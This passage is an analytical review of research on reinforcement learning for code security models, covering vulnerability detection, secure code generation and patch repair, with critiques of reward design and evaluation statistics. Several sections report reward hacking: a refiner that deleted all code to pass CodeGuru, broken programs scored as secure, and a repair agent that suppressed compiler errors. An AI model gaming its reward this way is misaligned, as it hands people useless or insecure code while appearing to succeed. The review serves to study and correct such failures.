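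A list of files is harder to guess than a yes-or-no label because a repository may contain thousands of files, and F1 penalises a model that submits half of them to be safe. But the list does not include an explanation, so a model could learn where each kind of weakness usually occurs, such as upload handlers for flaws that let an attacker reach forbidden directories, and submit those files without recognising the flaw inside them. That would still help a human reviewer decide where to start, but it is a different skill from finding a vulnerability.

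Some indirect evidence suggests that Antares learned general search skills along with security knowledge. On a test of finding the files relevant to ordinary bug reports, the 3-billion-parameter model came close to a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically for that job. Researchers could test how much Antares relies on the typical locations of flaws by running the same search on a repository before and after a fix. The file usually keeps its path after the fix, so a model that still submits it probably recognised the location rather than the bug.

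## Training with a scanner or detector as the judge of secure code

A vulnerability detector can supply the reward for training a model to write secure code. The model writes several programs for each programming request and receives a higher reward for those in which the detector finds no vulnerabilities. The detector may be a static analyser or a language model trained on labelled vulnerabilities. Neither needs a proof-of-concept exploit or a working environment, so researchers can score as many programs as training requires.

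This design is weak because a detector can report no flaws in code that is useless or insecure. An empty file contains no vulnerabilities, and a scanner may find none in a program with a syntax error because it cannot parse the code. A scanner also misses flaws its rules do not cover, and a trained detector can miss flaws unlike those in its training data. Researchers therefore add other terms to the reward, and the results depend heavily on what those terms check.

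### A refiner that deleted the code

The clearest case of reward hacking comes from *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, by Naik, Xie and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. The team entered Amazon's 2025 Nova AI Challenge, in which some teams attack coding models and others defend them. Their "refiner" is an 8-billion-parameter model that takes a Python program and is meant to return a version without vulnerabilities. It quickly learned to delete all the code under their first reward, which was +1 if Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru found nothing in the new program, 0 if it found a vulnerability, and −1 if there was no program to scan.

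Deleting code scores higher than repairing it under this reward. After SFT, the refiner removed all CodeGuru warnings from about half of the vulnerable programs the team had collected in earlier contest rounds, so attempts at repair would average roughly 0.5, while deletion gets +1 almost every time. The −1 for a missing program didn't prevent deletion, presumably because a nearly empty file is still valid Python.

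Naik and colleagues first tried multiplying the reward by how closely the new program's text matched a known good repair. This stopped the deletions, but learning stalled because most flaws have several sound repairs and the reward favoured only one. The share of contest programs without warnings rose only from 51.5% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 58.5%.

They then had a judge model rate each clean program from 1 to 5 for how thorough the repair was and how well it kept the original behaviour. A program rated 1 received no reward, the same as a program with warnings. The share of clean programs rose to 82.0%, but responses averaged 1,122 tokens, compared with 522 under the similarity reward. The refiner was writing longer plans and programs to score higher on thoroughness, and it sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Penalties for length reduced this problem. The team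 also trained a second model to write programs that the refiner could not fix, which yielded 52,000 harder training examples. With these changes and more training steps, the best refiner reached 96.3% clean programs with responses of 739 tokens.

These percentages come from CodeGuru, the same tool that set the reward. CodeGuru also selected the vulnerable programs for the training data and screened the repairs that the refiner imitated during SFT. A kind of flaw that CodeGuru has no rule for would rarely enter the training data, would never reduce the reward and would not affect the test result. This setup made sense for the contest, which also scored vulnerabilities with CodeGuru, but the results show how well the refiner's programs pass CodeGuru's checks and are much weaker evidence that those programs are secure.

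The evidence that the refiner's repairs preserve functionality is also limited. Its reward included no tests, only the judge's opinion. The team ran the refiner on another model's answers to competition-style programming problems and found no change in the share that passed the problems' tests. But most such programs probably need no security repair, and the team had trained the refiner to leave secure code alone, so the result shows only that it usually does so. Testing its repairs would require running vulnerable programs before and after the refiner changed them.

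Naik and colleagues measured the loss of functionality more directly, in the model that writes the original code. The training reward combined a judge's ratings for safety and helpfulness with CodeGuru's results, and halved the judge's part if an answer omitted expected code. After training, the model's score on executable programming problems dropped by 10%. The team then rebalanced the data and added 848 programming prompts with a separate reward based on running the code: 1.5 for solving a problem that the earlier model had failed, 1 for solving one it had also solved, and −1 for failing one it had solved. These changes nearly eliminated the loss. This suggests that running tests protects functionality better than a judge's ratings do, although the team rebalanced the data at the same time. The tests covered different prompts from those meant to elicit vulnerabilities, so the reward never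 checked the same program for both functionality and security.

### Clean programs that do not run

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combined tests and a scanner in one reward. They used PPO to train a DeepSeek-Coder model with 1.3 billion parameters on competitive programming problems in Python. The reward weights functionality at 0.6 and the result from Bandit, a static analyser for Python, at 0.4. The functionality score has stages, because a small model fails nearly every test at first and would otherwise learn nothing. A program scores 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed.

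Sijwali and Saha evaluated four versions of the model on 20 prompts each. Bandit found no security issues in any of the programs, but only one version passed any tests, and only on one prompt, which is the 5% success rate they report. That version wrote 12 valid Python programs out of 20. The worst version wrote only three, so its other 17 programs could not run.

Every program, including these broken ones, received the full security score of 0.4 because Bandit reported no issues. The average total reward was 0.40 for three versions and 0.41 for the fourth. (Under the staged scale, 12 valid programs would have raised the average by at least 0.07, so the published averages seem to count only the tests passed.) Sijwali and Saha acknowledge that the security score did not distinguish between the models in this evaluation.

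They call the study a pilot, and 20 prompts can show little more than that the training software works. One success in 20 is hardly different from none. Even if Bandit flagged 14% of a version's programs in the long run, there would be about a 5% chance that 20 programs in a row would pass without a flag. The increase in programs with valid syntax, from nine after SFT to 12 after reinforcement learning, could easily be chance too. The problems are also a poor test of security, because a program that reads numbers and prints an answer rarely needs to build a database query or check a password.

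The authors' larger benchmark of untrained models is more informative:

| Model | Clean (%) | Valid syntax (%) | All tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B | 99.7 | 20.2 | 1.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99.5 | 48.9 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.3 | 83.4 | 14.3 |

The model that writes the least valid code looks the most secure. If only valid programs trigger warnings, about 4.4% of DeepSeek-Coder's valid programs have one, compared with about 1.0% for CodeLlama and 1.5% for StarCoder2. Counting only valid programs shrinks the gap between DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2 from twelvefold to threefold. Security rates are therefore hard to interpret unless they cover only programs that work, or at least run.

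### Training a detector to replace the scanner

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) replace the static analyser with a trained detector. They argue that static analysers cover only certain flaws and languages, run too slowly to check thousands of programs per training step, and often need code that compiles. Their system, SecCoderX, first trains the detector and then uses it to train a separate model that writes code.

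The detector starts as Qwen3-8B and goes through SFT on about 37,000 code samples, each with an analysis by GPT-4.1. Each analysis describes what the code does, lists the types of vulnerability it might contain and then examines each one. The prompt to GPT-4.1 included the correct label and an instruction not to use it, so GPT-4.1 may have reasoned backwards from the answer. GRPO follows, again with a label reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

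To get programs for the detector to score, Wu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro vulnerable code from existing datasets and prompted it to describe projects where similar code might appear. They then generated programming requests designed to lead a developer into a particular flaw without mentioning it. One request is for a function that creates a directory from a user-supplied path, where a developer could easily let the path lead outside the intended folder. The 24,000 requests cover 24 CWE categories and five languages. When the detector scores a program, its prompt includes the flaw that the request was designed to provoke, which narrows the search.

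On four detection benchmarks, the detector has an average F1 of 67.9%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3%. That sounds respectable, but a detector that flags everything would score 66.7% on a benchmark with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe samples. The benchmarks appear to have this balance, since models that flag almost everything have a precision near 50%. On that assumption, the published precision and recall imply the following rates:

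| Benchmark | Vulnerable samples flagged (%) | Safe samples flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 81 | 80 |
| SVEN | 84 | 61 |
| ProSec | 89 | 68 |
| R2Vul | 71 | 27 |

The detector barely separates vulnerable programs from safe ones on PrimeVul. It does best on R2Vul, whose training data supplied the GRPO stage. ProSec, a collection of synthetic coding data, is probably closest to what the detector would judge during training. On ProSec, it would give the security reward to 11% of vulnerable programs and 32% of safe ones. This signal is usable but noisy, and it favours programs that look obviously safe over those that are safe for less visible reasons.

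Wu and colleagues present one example as a success even though the trained detector's explanation is wrong. The example is a function from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that can write outside its allotted memory. The detector reaches the right verdict and identifies the right statement. According to its explanation, the function writes to memory before checking the batch number, but the printed code does the check first. The explanation also omits that the check rejects batch numbers that are too large but lets negative ones through.

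### Terms that keep the code in place

Wu and colleagues expected a model to exploit this detector by writing very little, so they compare each new program with the one that the original model wrote for the same request. The reward is

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{security}} + r_{\text{length}} + r_{\text{security}} \cdot r_{\text{length}} \cdot (1 + r_{\text{tree}})$$

The security term is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the new program has roughly 30% fewer to 50% more lines than the original, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The tree term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original's syntax tree, a map of its statements and expressions, reappears in the new program. The format term is 1 if the code is in a marked block, so that the software can extract it.

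A program of similar length that the detector calls safe, with a tree score of 0.8, earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. A vulnerable program of similar length earns 2. An empty block earns 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3, even though the detector finds no vulnerability in it. The multiplication turns a "safe" verdict on a drastically shortened program into a larger penalty.

The same rule can penalize good code. Suppose a model replaces 20 lines of fragile input handling with 12 lines that use a well-tested library. The new program is 40% shorter, so with a tree score of 0.5 it earns 1 + 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, less than the vulnerable original earns. The tree term can also reward bad code. It ignores variable names, so a length check on the wrong variable scores as well as one on the right variable. The reward is computed without running the program. It also encourages the model to stay close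 to the original answer even if that answer was wrong.

Wu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, each with one term removed, and tested them on two benchmarks, CyberSecEval and CWEval. "Effective safety" is the average functionality score across all programs, with insecure programs scored as 0. The table shows averages over the two benchmarks.

| Training reward | Secure (%) | Functionality (%) | Effective safety (%) |
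|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| Full reward | 54.0 | 56.3 | 35.8 |
| Without the security term | 48.1 | 59.7 | 33.2 |
| Without the length term | 48.3 | 57.1 | 33.5 |
| Without the tree term | 56.0 | 50.8 | 36.4 |
| Without the format term | 55.4 | 54.6 | 36.4 |

Nearly all of the security gain disappears without the detector's score, so the detector helps despite its false alarms. The tree term shows the trade-off between security and functionality most clearly. Removing it raises security by 2.0 points but lowers functionality by 5.6, and the combined measure hardly changes.

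Removing the length term lowers security by 5.7 points and slightly raises functionality. If the term mainly prevented deletion, removing it should have produced code that looks more secure and works less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that the term helps by keeping the search close to the original program, but they did not test this. There is no sign in their ablation that the model started deleting code, perhaps because the tree term also discourages it. The full reward also isn't the best setting on their own combined measure, although the differences of about half a point are too small to rank settings from what appear to be single runs.

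### Whether the gains survive another checker

Unlike Naik and colleagues, Wu and colleagues measure security with tools that were not used in the reward. CyberSecEval applies static rules to the generated code, while CWEval runs it against tests for functionality and security. Security improved on both, so the model is unlikely to have learned only how to pass the detector used in training.

The improvement is weaker on tests that run the generated programs. On CWEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B went from 33.6% secure to 38.7%, but its functionality fell from 60.2% to 56.1%, so effective safety rose only 1.4 points. Effective safety rose 3.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter version of the same model and fell 0.9 points for CodeLlama 7B. On CyberSecEval, all three models gained 3 to 5 points. That benchmark has no functional tests, so Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate whether each program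 met the request. They checked 50 ratings by hand and found the "vast majority" correct, but gave no number.

Static rules can also favor the same code as a detector. In Wu and colleagues' example from CyberSecEval, the task is to write a C function that appends a slash to a string. The original model reserves enough memory and then copies the string with `strcpy`, which has a bad reputation because it does not limit how much it copies. The trained model measures the string once and copies exactly that many characters. Wu and colleagues explain that the first version would overflow if another part of the program lengthened the string after the memory was reserved but before the copy. This could happen, but both versions are safe in ordinary use. If the benchmark's rules flag `strcpy` by name, as many scanners do, replacing it improves the score much more than it improves protection. Both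 versions also reject a string exactly as long as the limit, although the request was to reject only longer ones, so the trained model kept what looks like a small bug.

SecCoderX still compares well with earlier training methods. One of them, ProSec, raised CodeLlama's security score on CyberSecEval from 64.5% to 77.0%, but its functionality score fell from 36.3% to 13.9%, which cut effective safety by more than half. Judged by the security score alone, ProSec would have looked successful. SecCoderX avoided such a large loss of functionality, but it improved effective safety less than using a larger model did. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder reaches an effective safety of 41.8% without SecCoderX training, compared with 35.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version with it.

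### Smart contracts without a functional reward

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation*, train SmartCoder-R1, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The model writes functions for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital assets on a blockchain. The reward gives 0.3 if the code compiles, 0.5 if a set of pattern rules and static analysis scripts finds no vulnerability, and 0.2 if the answer contains at least three steps of reasoning followed by the code. No part of the reward measures functionality.

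*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, says this mixture resists reward hacking better than a single measure. The mixture rules out broken code, but a function with an empty body will usually compile and contains nothing for the rules to flag, so it could earn the full reward if three sentences of reasoning accompany it.

The rules can also miss errors in a contract's logic. Yu and colleagues give the example of a withdrawal function, written by the untrained model, that pays the developer a fee and then tries to send the recipient the entire original balance. After the fee, the account no longer holds that much. None of the checks they describe, such as those for missing access controls or integer overflow, covers this mistake.

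SmartCoder-R1 did not learn to write empty functions. Yu and colleagues wrote unit tests for 756 functions from real contracts. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that passed from 32.7% to 53.8%, and the share that compiled, passed and had no detected vulnerability from 24.2% to 50.5%. The gain in functionality is surprisingly large because the reward never tested for it. Compilation explains little of the gain, since the compilation rate rose by only 3.4 points. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of their training stages but do not isolate a mechanism.

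They measured security with Slither, a public scanner for smart contracts, and expert review of 100 programs. This check is more independent than reusing the training rules, although both rely largely on static analysis. The experts looked first at programs with serious Slither warnings, so their review could correct false alarms but was unlikely to find flaws in programs that Slither had passed.

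The main result, that 8.6% of the programs that compiled had vulnerabilities, is also uncertain. That is about 57 programs, but the paper reports 83 in its analysis of remaining flaws. If all 83 compiled, the rate would be 12.5%. Six other settings of the reward weights gave rates between 13.9% and 19.1%, and increasing the weight on security from 0.5 to 0.6 apparently made the code less secure. This sensitivity is surprising under GRPO, because when every answer in a group compiles and follows the format, only the security score varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. The chosen setting may therefore have done better partly by chance, and repeated training runs could show whether it did.

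## Training reports on small models that repair vulnerabilities

Vulnerability repair has a source of reward that secure code generation lacks: the developer's patch. Most vulnerabilities in public datasets already have one, so a program can score the model's patch by its similarity to the developer's, without an exploit, scanner or working build. *SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward because real-world repair datasets lack the build environments and tests needed to run every patch.

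### How similarity can misjudge a patch

Here are the developer's patch and two others for the earlier example of a 64-byte buffer and a length that the attacker controls. `len` is unsigned, and `src` holds at least `len` bytes.

```c
/* Developer's patch */
if (len > 64) return -1;
memcpy(buf, src, len);

/* Patch A: correct, but written differently */
if (len <= 64) memcpy(buf, src, len);
else return -1;

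/* Patch B: still vulnerable */
if (len > 640) return -1;
memcpy(buf, src, len);
```

Patch A does what the developer's patch does. Patch B lets an attacker write up to 576 bytes past the end of the buffer. BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures how many of a text's runs of one to four consecutive tokens also occur in a reference. If `-1` counts as one token, patch B scores 0.84 and patch A scores 0.60. If BLEU were the reward in a GRPO group containing both patches, the vulnerable patch would receive the higher reward.

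Comparing program structure helps patches A and B equally, because both match the developer's control flow and data flow despite the wrong number in patch B. A test with the earlier exploit, which used a length of 65,535, could not distinguish the two patches either.

### Vul-R2: from multiple choice to free repair

In *Vul-R2*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to repair C and C++ code. The model receives the vulnerable code with the faulty lines marked, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It also receives the CWE type and its description, and it writes replacements for the marked lines.

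For SFT, OpenAI's o3 wrote step-by-step reasoning for each repair, with access to the developer's patch so it could check and revise that reasoning. Wen and colleagues discarded samples with wrong answers or missing reasoning and mixed the rest with competitive programming problems.

Reinforcement learning then has an easy stage and a hard one. In the easy stage, the model picks one of several candidate repairs and writes out the repaired code. The candidates are the developer's patch and answers that the model wrote earlier. The published algorithm checks only the format of those earlier answers before using them as wrong options. If one is a sound repair, like patch A, the model loses reward for choosing it.

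In the hard stage, the model writes a repair without any options. A critic model compares it with the developer's patch $y$ and decides whether it solves the problem. The answer $o$ then earns

$$R(o) = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the critic rejects it} \\ 1 + \mathrm{Sim}(o, y) & \text{if the critic accepts it} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a textual similarity between 0 and 1. A separate reward of +1 or −1 depends on the format.

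The critic's acceptance is worth at least three points more than its rejection, which should protect sound repairs that look different from the developer's. But the update, like GRPO, normalises rewards within each group of 16 answers. If the critic accepts all 16 and they all follow the format, only similarity determines which ones the update reinforces. The update would then favour copies of the developer's line over Patch A. Patch B would earn nearly 2 if the critic missed the wrong number. The critic is the same Qwen model from which Vul-R2 was trained.

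Wen and colleagues trained on PrimeVul, a large collection of real C and C++ fixes, and tested on 435 of its cases. They also tested on SVEN, a smaller collection with manually checked labels, without further training. The main test counts repairs that match the developer's token for token. Models could submit up to ten candidates per vulnerability, except o3, which had five.

| Model | Exact matches on PrimeVul | Exact matches on SVEN |
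|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 32 (7.4%) | 30 (8.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 43 (9.9%) | 42 (11.4%) |
| SFT without reasoning | 59 (13.6%) | 112 (30.4%) |
| SFT with reasoning and programming problems | 97 (22.3%) | 137 (37.2%) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 103 (23.7%) | 142 (38.6%) |
| Vul-R2 (SFT, then reinforcement learning) | 108 (24.8%) | 144 (39.1%) |

Wen and colleagues report that Vul-R2 scores 8.78 points higher on SVEN than a model given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without reasoning. Most of that gain comes from better SFT data. Reinforcement learning after the full SFT stage adds 1.9 points on SVEN, or seven repairs, and 2.5 points on PrimeVul. Differences this small could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning without SFT does about as well as the full SFT stage, so the model may learn largely the same thing from both.

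The training probably teaches, in part, how developers write patches. o3 supplied the reasoning for SFT, yet it has fewer exact matches than the untrained Qwen model. o3 was at a disadvantage because it had five candidates instead of ten, but it is unlikely to be worse at repair than a much weaker model. More likely, many of its repairs differ from the developer's text, and all of those count as failures under exact match.

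In one of Wen and colleagues' success stories, Vul-R2 adds the same missing check on the number of arguments as the developer did but leaves out two optional pairs of parentheses, so the repair fails a strict comparison of tokens. In another example, code shifts a value and stores the result in a 64-bit variable, and Vul-R2 converts the value to `unsigned long` before the shift. Wen and colleagues mark this repair as correct although, according to Vul-R2's explanation, the type may have only 32 bits. `unsigned long` has 32 bits on 64-bit Windows, so a shift of 32 bits or more would still go wrong there.

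The gains on SVEN are also uncertain evidence of transfer. SFT without reasoning raised exact matches by 3.7 points on PrimeVul's test set but by 19 points on SVEN, which is surprising for a dataset the model supposedly never trained on. SVEN covers only nine CWE types, and its repairs may follow more familiar patterns. The larger gain could also come from SVEN fixes that appear in PrimeVul's training data. Wen and colleagues report no check for this overlap, which would only require searching the training set for SVEN's functions.

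### SeCuRepair: rewarding similar structure

Yang, Zhang and colleagues set out to reward repairs that work like the developer's but use different text. They started with Qwen2.5-7B and used SFT to teach it to name the type of flaw, explain the cause and plan a repair before writing the patch. GRPO followed, with the reward

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{BLEU} + \mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{AST}} + \mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{DFG}} + \mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{CFG}}}{4}$$

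The last three terms compare the patches' syntax trees, data flow and control flow. A patch that doesn't parse earns 0. Training begins with fixes that change one or two separate places in a function and gradually adds more complex ones, while keeping the easier cases.

Two of the four terms don't penalise unnecessary code. $\mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{AST}}$ is the share of the developer's subtrees that also appear in the model's patch, and $\mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{DFG}}$ is the same for data-flow links. A patch that contains everything in the developer's version plus five needless checks gets the maximum score on both. The BLEU and control-flow terms discourage such additions, so the overall effect is uncertain. But human reviewers commonly found excessive checks that might change the program's behaviour in the model's imperfect patches.

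Yang, Zhang and colleagues put each project in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so that a model could not raise its test score by memorising a project's habits. With this split, every model they tested matched the developer's patch exactly less than 5% of the time, so they measured success with CodeBLEU, a similarity score from 0 to 100%. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.6% to 36.1% on BigVul, the dataset used for training, and from 25.9% to 31.3% on 1,554 pairs of functions from other projects.

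CodeBLEU combines overlap in tokens, syntax trees and data flow, which are also three of the four terms in the reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had already used it to select the SFT examples. As with Naik and colleagues' use of CodeGuru, a higher score mainly confirms that the model learned what the reward measured. Training with the full reward improved CodeBLEU by a relative 7.7% over training with a reward based on BLEU alone, but the full reward added two terms that CodeBLEU also counts.

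In a more direct test of whether the model understands the code, the researchers renamed a local variable in each function to a random string, which doesn't change what the code does. CodeBLEU fell by 3.4% for SeCuRepair and by 14.8% for VulMaster, an older repair model trained by imitation. SeCuRepair therefore depends less on familiar names, though the comparison doesn't show how much of that comes from reinforcement learning.

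They also had four people with security experience compare 309 patches with the developer's version, on a scale from 1 (not similar) to 5 (the same behaviour):

| Rating | SeCuRepair | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 130 | 155 |
| 3 | 124 | 104 |
| 4 | 24 | 31 |
| 5 | 31 | 19 |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues count any patch rated 3 or higher as a workable draft, a standard met by 58% of SeCuRepair's patches and 50% of GPT-4o's. A rating of 3 means the fix is partial or contains unnecessary logic. A partial fix may save a developer time, but it can leave the program open to attack. SeCuRepair had 55 patches rated 4 or 5 (about 18%), and GPT-4o had 50 (about 16%). The reviewers didn't rate patches from the version of the model that preceded reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether that stage improved the repairs.

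### Team Atlanta's model for finding the right code

*Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes an approach that the research group Team Atlanta took for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for automated systems that find and patch vulnerabilities. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters chooses which parts of a large codebase to show a bigger model, which then writes the patch.

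The idea came from a vulnerability in the web server Nginx. The team's patching agent tried to fix it 20 times, but only five patches compiled because the prompt lacked two type definitions. When the prompt included them, 18 of 20 compiled.

The retrieval model starts with a crash log and has four rounds to request functions, types and constants by name. In one of Team Atlanta's examples, a web server uses a number from a client's request to set a bit in a bitmap. The bitmap holds 128 bits, but the faulty check accepts numbers up to 1,023. The model first requested the function named in the crash log, then the bitmap's type definition and a constant that sets the highest valid number at 63. The larger model could then write the correct check, but its patches consistently failed without the constant.

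Team Atlanta used GRPO with groups of 12 attempts. One reward covers the format of the requests. The other depends on whether the final patch, written by GPT-4.1 during training, compiles, preserves functionality and fixes the vulnerability. This second reward is much closer to real protection than textual similarity is, and patch A would pass as easily as the developer's version. Reward hacking is also harder because the small model only chooses what GPT-4.1 receives, and can't delete a feature or suppress an error itself. But the small model still earns reward if GPT-4.1 writes a partial fix that passes the checks, or a good fix that didn't depend on the retrieved code.

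Such a reward is sparse. Team Atlanta describes long periods with no successful patch on some projects. On other projects, one attempt in a group succeeded well before the average rose. If all 12 attempts in a group earn the same format reward, a single success has an advantage of about +3.3, so the update can strongly reinforce that lucky search.

The team trained the model on seven vulnerabilities, one at a time, moving on when progress levelled off. It then tested three saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, on 18 vulnerabilities. The checkpoints produced 9, 11 and 10 sound patches. With so few cases, the differences between them mean little, and the last checkpoint's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters.

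Team Atlanta say that reinforcement learning significantly improved the choice of context, but they describe the untrained model's performance only as a fair baseline and give no result for it on the same 18 cases. If GPT-4.1 could fix nine of the vulnerabilities with the untrained model's help, training would have added almost nothing. They also don't say whether the 18 cases include the seven used in training. If the cases do include them, and each checkpoint solved all seven, the checkpoints solved only two, four and three of the 11 new cases.

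Team Atlanta also report that training on one vulnerability at a time degraded what the model had learned from earlier cases. They suggest mixing old cases back in as training continues. SeCuRepair's training schedule keeps earlier cases for the same reason.

In the AIxCC final, the agent that used this model fixed a buffer overflow in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. The faulty code limited how many bytes it copied, but not the position where it then wrote a terminating zero. The patch used the limited length for both. Team Atlanta takes this as evidence that the model can handle new vulnerabilities in large codebases. It is one success, though, and the function that needed the repair already appeared in the crash log.

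The overall competition results can't supply the missing evidence. According to the team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), the full system ran many patching agents and aimed for at least one correct patch among all their attempts. Only one of the six agents built in-house was designed for a custom model, and the other five used commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Adapting GRPO to weak feedback

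Running a patch gives useful feedback, but often on only part of what the repair must do. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, call feedback weak if every good repair passes the check but some bad ones do too. They studied compile errors in C and C++ code, not vulnerabilities, and their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model is larger than the other models here, but vulnerability repair has the same problem. A patch that doesn't compile is certainly wrong, but one that compiles may have commented out the faulty line or replaced a function with an empty stub.

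When Li, Su and colleagues rewarded the model only for code that compiled, the compile rate rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stagnated or declined slightly. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model learned shortcuts for producing code that passed the compiler.

Their first change was a reward with three levels: 0 for code that doesn't compile, 0.5 for code that compiles but isn't a correct repair, and 1 for a correct repair. A large model, Kimi-K2.5, judges whether a repair does the same thing as the developer's. Before training, the researchers removed changes from each developer's patch that weren't needed to fix the error, so that the judge wouldn't compare repairs against them. The same cleanup could improve vulnerability datasets, because security commits often include unrelated changes.

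The middle reward level helps the model learn while correct repairs are still rare, but it prevents shortcuts less well than the reward values would lead one to expect. Suppose that one of eight attempts is correct, two only compile and five fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are +2.12, +0.71 and −0.71, and GRPO still reinforces the two attempts that only compile. If no attempt is correct and two compile, those two each get +1.73, the same advantage that two correct repairs would get in their place. GRPO discourages code that merely compiles only when the group's mean reward exceeds 0.5.

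The results suggest that the judge's verdict matters more than the middle level. With a two-level reward, given only for correct repairs, 47.5% of repairs were correct, compared with 48.0% for three levels, a difference of two cases out of 400. But the model trained with three levels produced repairs that compiled somewhat more often, and it more often stopped on its own before running out of steps.

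The second change is for long attempts, in which ordinary GRPO gives every action the same credit. Kimi-K2.5 scores each step for how much it contributed to the repair. In a successful attempt, a step that scores 0.9 gets 1.5 times the normal weight if the average score is 0.6. In an attempt with a negative advantage, the weights are reversed so that useful steps are penalized less. The scores don't affect the comparison between attempts, which makes it harder for the model being trained to gain reward by adding steps that only look productive. With the same starting checkpoint, this change raised correct repairs from 48.0% to 53.0% and cut the average attempt from 23.5 steps to 17.0. Li, Su and colleagues calculate that a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance on these 400 cases (p ≈ 0.006), but each setting appears to have been trained only once, so another run could give a different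 gap.

The third change deals with attempts that fail for reasons outside the model's control, such as a crashed container or a compiler that ran out of memory. The model doesn't learn from the text of those attempts, but they still count as 0 in the group average. If seven attempts succeed and the eighth fails because of a crash, each success gets an advantage of +0.38, even though all seven were equally good.

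Overall, the share of correct repairs rose from 38.5% before training to 53.5% after. When people reviewed 200 repairs that the judge had accepted, they rejected 24, including 11 that only suppressed the compiler's error message. A similar reward for vulnerabilities could give partial credit for stopping a known exploit and full credit for fixing the flaw itself, but the judge would have to recognise every remaining way to exploit it.

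### What the success rates can establish

Each of these projects measures success differently and gives the model different help:

| System | What counts as success | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Vul-R2 | The same tokens as the developer's patch | The lines to change, CWE type and description |
| SeCuRepair | Resemblance to the developer's patch | The function, with details such as the flaw's location and CWE type |
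| Team Atlanta's retrieval model | A patch that compiles, keeps functionality and fixes the flaw | A crash log, four rounds of retrieval and GPT-4.1 to write the patch |
| Li, Su and colleagues' compile-error agent | Code that compiles and that a judge accepts | An error report, recent changes to the code, and a compiler to use during the attempt |

Ranking these systems by success rate would be meaningless. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, reviewed 66 repair systems and found that results are often not comparable, even on the same named benchmark. Researchers use different versions of the benchmark, allow different numbers of attempts, and make different assumptions about whether the model already knows where the fault is. Their tests also vary in how many bad patches they catch.

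The figures are more useful for comparing two training methods within one study. They show that Vul-R2's SFT data mattered more than its reinforcement learning, and that scoring individual steps probably helped with compile errors. Team Atlanta's results can't be used even for this comparison because the untrained model's score is missing.

None of the figures measures the share of vulnerabilities that a model fixes. Exact matching probably understates that share for Vul-R2, because some of its other 327 PrimeVul answers may be sound repairs written differently. Tests that run the patch tend to overstate it, since they can accept patches that leave part of the flaw open. Similarity scores can be too high or too low, and a CodeBLEU of 31% doesn't mean that 31% of the patches work.

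## Audits of patches that pass the validity check

A harness usually checks a patch by building the program, running the project's own tests and replaying the known PoC. Team Atlanta's reward has roughly this form. The check only loosely matches the three conditions of real protection, because it tries one PoC rather than every route an attacker could take, assumes the project's tests cover all intended behaviour, and does not check for new flaws.

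Several recent studies further tested patches that had passed some or all of these steps. They found many bad patches, most of which fall into a few types.

### How a bad patch passes

Many bad patches add a check at the line where the program crashes, although the mistake lies elsewhere. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a case in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler passes up to 14 arguments of a method call separately and packs 15 or more into an array. For one kind of assignment, a wrong constant made the compiler skip the packing when there were exactly 15 arguments. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a pointer to an array. The developer corrected the constant in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the crash site that the value is an array, which stopped the PoC. The same mistake still causes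 an out-of-bounds read when a similar assignment is made to an array instead of a string. And if the first argument is an array, it passes the new check and the program silently unpacks the wrong data.

A patch can also stop the PoC by rejecting valid input. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DEEPDIFF*, give an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. A function turns a name into a number and uses the number as a position in a table, without checking that the table is large enough. In simplified form, the code and two patches look like this:

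```c
/* Vulnerable: parse() returns 0 on success */
if (parse(name, &type)) return NULL;
table[type] = create_file();

/* Developer's patch */
if (parse(name, &type)) return NULL;
if (type >= COUNT) return NULL;
table[type] = create_file();

/* Incorrect patch */
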